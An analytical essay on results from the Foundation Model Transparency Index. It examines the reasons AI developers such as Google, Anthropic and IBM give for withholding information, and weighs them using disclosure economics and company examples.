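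Protection against the theft of model weights is a good test of the security argument, because a careless disclosure about it could directly help a criminal. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point, including Google and Anthropic, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other facts. Wan and colleagues report that some companies published this information for the first time because of the Index. They believe that disclosing the required level of detail weakens security little, if at all.

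The sample answer for this indicator mentions encrypted storage, hardware-managed keys, monitoring for suspicious queries and monthly audits of staff access. A thief would learn roughly what to expect but not how to get past it. Google wrote more about other kinds of attack, but got the point because it linked to a framework that covers theft. So companies can describe their defences in general terms when they want to. But not every detail is safe to publish. A list of easily edited data sources, for example, could help an attacker more than a general description of a company's encryption.

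Google has a better case for withholding the code and prompts it uses to test its safeguards, because attackers could reuse any prompt that gets past a safeguard. None of the 13 companies publishes this material. But Google could report how often its model gave harmful answers before and after it added the safeguards, without publishing the prompts. Google compared successive versions of the model instead, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards contributed.

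Anthropic worries that an organisation chart naming people who work on sensitive parts of a model could expose them to threats or recruitment by spies. The Index asks only for the structure of the teams and the number or proportion of people in each, so Anthropic could provide this without naming anyone, as AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer did. Anthropic also objected that its teams keep changing, but it could date the chart.

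### Copyright and liability

Wan and colleagues think that copyright litigation discourages developers from disclosing their data sources, although Google and Anthropic do not mention it when they explain why they withhold theirs. Courts have not settled when training on copyrighted work is lawful. A company that believes it has done nothing wrong could still face years of legal costs if it published a list in which thousands of rights holders could find their own work. The sums at stake can be large. Anthropic, for example, settled with authors for $1.5 billion.

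The fear of copyright lawsuits deserves less sympathy than the fear of poisoning. A poisoned model could harm anyone who uses it, whereas the money a company loses in a copyright case may compensate people whose work it copied unlawfully. Secrecy protects the company from those people's claims or, if it copied nothing unlawfully, saves it the expense of proving so.

A developer that named its licensed suppliers would not be admitting to unlawful copying, but it would take some risk, because any publisher missing from the list would know it had not been paid. Amazon mentioned its agreement with *The New York Times*, which it had already announced, but earned no point because it did not make clear whether it had other suppliers. Disclosing the size of the data and its mix of languages would be even less risky, since neither identifies any particular work. Fear of copyright suits can't fully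 explain why eight companies disclosed nothing adequate about the contents of their data.

Companies may also fear that a published risk will become evidence against them. If a developer reports that its model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a patient who follows such advice can show that the company knew. Wan and colleagues suggest this is one reason 12 of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only four published results on their risks. All 13 published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court.

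That pattern fits a fear of lawsuits, but it would look much the same if companies published whatever helped them sell. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a lot to lose in court, were among the four companies that published risk results. Withholding results also carries legal risks, since a customer harmed by a danger the company had already found could argue that it should have warned them. A company that fears publishing individual incidents could report them to a regulator in confidence and publish only totals. Under California's law, large developers can no longer use fear of liability as a reason to publish nothing about catastrophic risks, but they can still use it for other risks.

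### Missing standards, missing figures and missing time

Google told the Index that precise and consistent measurement of training energy is "not technically feasible yet", and that no standard method exists. Google was especially concerned about public rankings. This concern is fair, because IBM and Writer counted water use so differently that ranking their totals would put IBM at a disadvantage for using measurements from its own data centre.

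But the Index accepts an estimate to one significant figure, with an explanation of the method. Google has since developed its own method to estimate the energy used by a typical Gemini prompt, and it could do the same for training.

A company that is unsure of a figure can also give a range. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and emitted between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The electricity range is narrow enough to be useful, while the emissions range is so wide that it gives little idea of the true figure. Even so, readers can see from it how uncertain AI21 Labs was.

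Some companies do not have the figures because a supplier holds them. The Index accepts this reason if the company names the supplier. Google could not have given it for energy, because it trains its models on its own chips. Anthropic relies on computers from Google and Amazon and might have been able to give it, but called the information proprietary instead. IBM said that its contract with one supplier forbids it to disclose what it pays for licensed data, and earned the point. Anthropic made no such claim about its own contracts. The rule's weakness is that outsiders have to take a company's word for what its contracts contain or what its suppliers refuse to provide.

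Lack of time is a bigger obstacle for some questions than for others. Answering 100 questions within four to six weeks, with lawyers checking what the company can release, is a burden. Yet Writer, which lists 22 people on its model team, answered them all and came second. Most developers already know facts such as the size of their training data, so for those questions the main work is getting permission to publish the answers.

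Other disclosures require new work. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how well their internal models do on tests of AI research skills, but they concede that such tests are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. The extra burden is limited, though, because developers already run similar tests for major releases. Reporting train-test overlap would take only some new work. Google already compares test questions with its training data to remove matches, but it reports no figure for the overlap that remains. A company with too few staff to answer every question could start by disclosing the facts it already has.

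### IBM as a counterexample

These obstacles do not make disclosure impossible. IBM has competitors, customers who might sue and shareholders to answer to, yet it scored 95 and disclosed enough to meet six indicators that no other company met.

IBM arguably has more to gain from disclosure than other developers, and less to lose. IBM Research says transparency has been one of Granite's selling points from the beginning. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it does not train on data from people's use of its products, so questions about such data were easy to answer. It publishes Granite's weights, so it could not keep the design secret anyway. And Granite is small, so a company building one of the most capable models would probably learn little from IBM's methods.

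The argument that disclosure is more sensitive for larger models is persuasive for compute, cost and training methods. It is much less persuasive for the share of Korean in the training data, the protections for data workers or the list of outside testers, which do not become more sensitive just because a model is larger. DeepSeek's disclosures also weaken the argument slightly for compute. Its R1 was far larger than Granite and competed with leading American models, yet DeepSeek earned four of the nine points for compute, including one for explaining how it divided its computing between teams, though it did not disclose the total. Writer, which keeps its weights closed, earned all nine points, but its model is also much smaller than the largest models.

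Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own choices matter a great deal. They write that even without IBM, Midjourney and Mistral, scores on every large upstream topic range from 0 to 90 per cent. Their results support this for data acquisition, where AI21 Labs scores 92 per cent and xAI scores 0, and for compute, where Writer scores 100 per cent and Anthropic scores 0. They do not support it for the contents of the data, where the highest score among the remaining companies is Writer's 40 per cent. Only IBM scores higher on that topic, and one unusual company is weak evidence of what the others could disclose without serious harm to themselves.

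### Why silence goes unpunished

In theory, almost every company should disclose the quality of its product, because buyers will assume the worst of those that don't. Suppose each company knows its product's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally common, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A company can either prove its quality for free or stay silent. If all of them stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5, so every company above 0.5 would earn more by proving its quality. Buyers would then realise that the remaining silent companies were all below 0.5 and pay them only 0.25. Companies above 0.25 would then disclose too, and this would continue until only those with the very lowest quality had no reason to disclose. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties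 and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that the argument breaks down if disclosure has a cost, such as helping a competitor. Call the cost c, and suppose that companies below some quality t stay silent. Their average quality is t/2, so buyers pay them that much. A company whose quality is exactly t must do equally well either way. It gets t − c if it speaks and t/2 if it doesn't:

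t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Companies that stay silent | What buyers pay a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Above 0.5 | All | 0.5 |

If disclosure costs 0.4, a company with a quality of 0.7 gets 0.3 by disclosing and 0.4 by staying silent. Buyers know that many good companies are in this position, so they no longer take silence as a sign of a bad product. Bad companies can then stay silent too, giving the same reason as good companies that have real secrets.

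The model fits some of the Index's results. Nearly all the companies publish test scores, which are easy to release and which buyers look for. Only IBM provides a list of licensed sources, a disclosure that could bring lawsuits or help competitors. But several of the model's assumptions don't hold for AI developers, and most of these mismatches make withholding information even safer.

In the model, buyers care about the missing fact. Wan and colleagues suggest that ordinary consumers can make little direct use of information about how a company acquired its data. If consumers pay the same whether or not a developer names its sources, even a tiny cost of disclosure is enough to deter it. Businesses have more reason to ask, which is consistent with the higher transparency scores of developers that sell mainly to businesses.

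Buyers must also be sure that the company has the information. Suppose disclosure is free, but one company in five really doesn't know its own quality and has to stay silent. Buyers can't tell these companies from those that are hiding something. A company at the threshold t now compares its quality with the average of both groups:

t = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × t × t/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × t), so t ≈ 0.31

About 31 per cent of the companies that know their quality can now stay silent and pass for companies that don't. The Index makes this harder by rewarding companies that admit they lack a figure, which gives those that don't know a reason to say so.

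The economic model also assumes that a company can prove what it says. AI developers mostly can't or don't prove their claims. For example, the training figures from the developer Writer are hard to reconcile, even though it earned full marks. If buyers can't tell true claims from false ones, an honest company gains less by disclosing information.

In the theoretical model, everyone agrees that 0.7 is better than 0.6. But nobody can say whether it is better for an AI model to have used more compute or less, because more may mean greater ability and less may mean better engineering. Buyers therefore have no particular reason to suspect the worst when a developer withholds that figure.

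The model also uses the same disclosure cost for every company, but the developers of the most advanced AI may have the most valuable secrets. In that case, some of the best companies stay silent, and buyers might even take silence as a sign of strength. Buyers who want to punish silence also need a more open competitor to switch to. Anthropic and OpenAI have such similar results in the Index that a customer who left one for the other would find many of the same gaps. Bommasani and colleagues found in 2025 that the industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency, so buyers also had no agreed standard for judging what a company left undisclosed.

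Developers probably withhold information mainly because buyers show little interest in it and claims are hard to check. Trade secrets and lawsuits can explain why developers withhold facts that could harm them if published, but not why so many withhold facts that carry little risk, such as the mix of languages in their data. The simplest explanation is that a developer gains almost nothing by publishing such facts.

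### What long answers cost the reader

More disclosure isn't always better for readers. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers have grown longer over the years. This is partly because the Index team asked for answers that readers could understand without opening other documents. Much of the added text is useful, but some of it hides the fact that the company didn't answer the question.

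Google gave no figure when asked how much carbon it had emitted in training Gemini 2.5. Instead, it wrote more than 250 words about cleaner electricity, chip manufacturing and efficient software. On water, it described how much of its supply came from areas where water was scarce, information that can't be traced to any one model. It also wrote about 300 words on the outside groups that tested Gemini before release, explaining that it paid them, let them turn off the safety filters and had them write their reports independently. It didn't name the groups, so readers can't look up their work or ask them what they found.

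An answer can also mislead by giving a precise figure for something other than what was asked. When the Index asked Amazon for the size of its training data, Amazon declined to give it and instead listed its models' context lengths, the amount of text each model can take into account at once. Nova Premier's is 1 million tokens. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens, so a reader who mistook the context length for the size of the training data would underestimate that size by a factor of a million or more.

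The Index gave no points for any of these answers, which limits the reward for padding. But it also gave none for one of the clearest answers in Amazon's report, that no outside organisation had direct access to its training data. The rules require a company to name at least one organisation with access, so Amazon scored the same as a company that had ignored the question.
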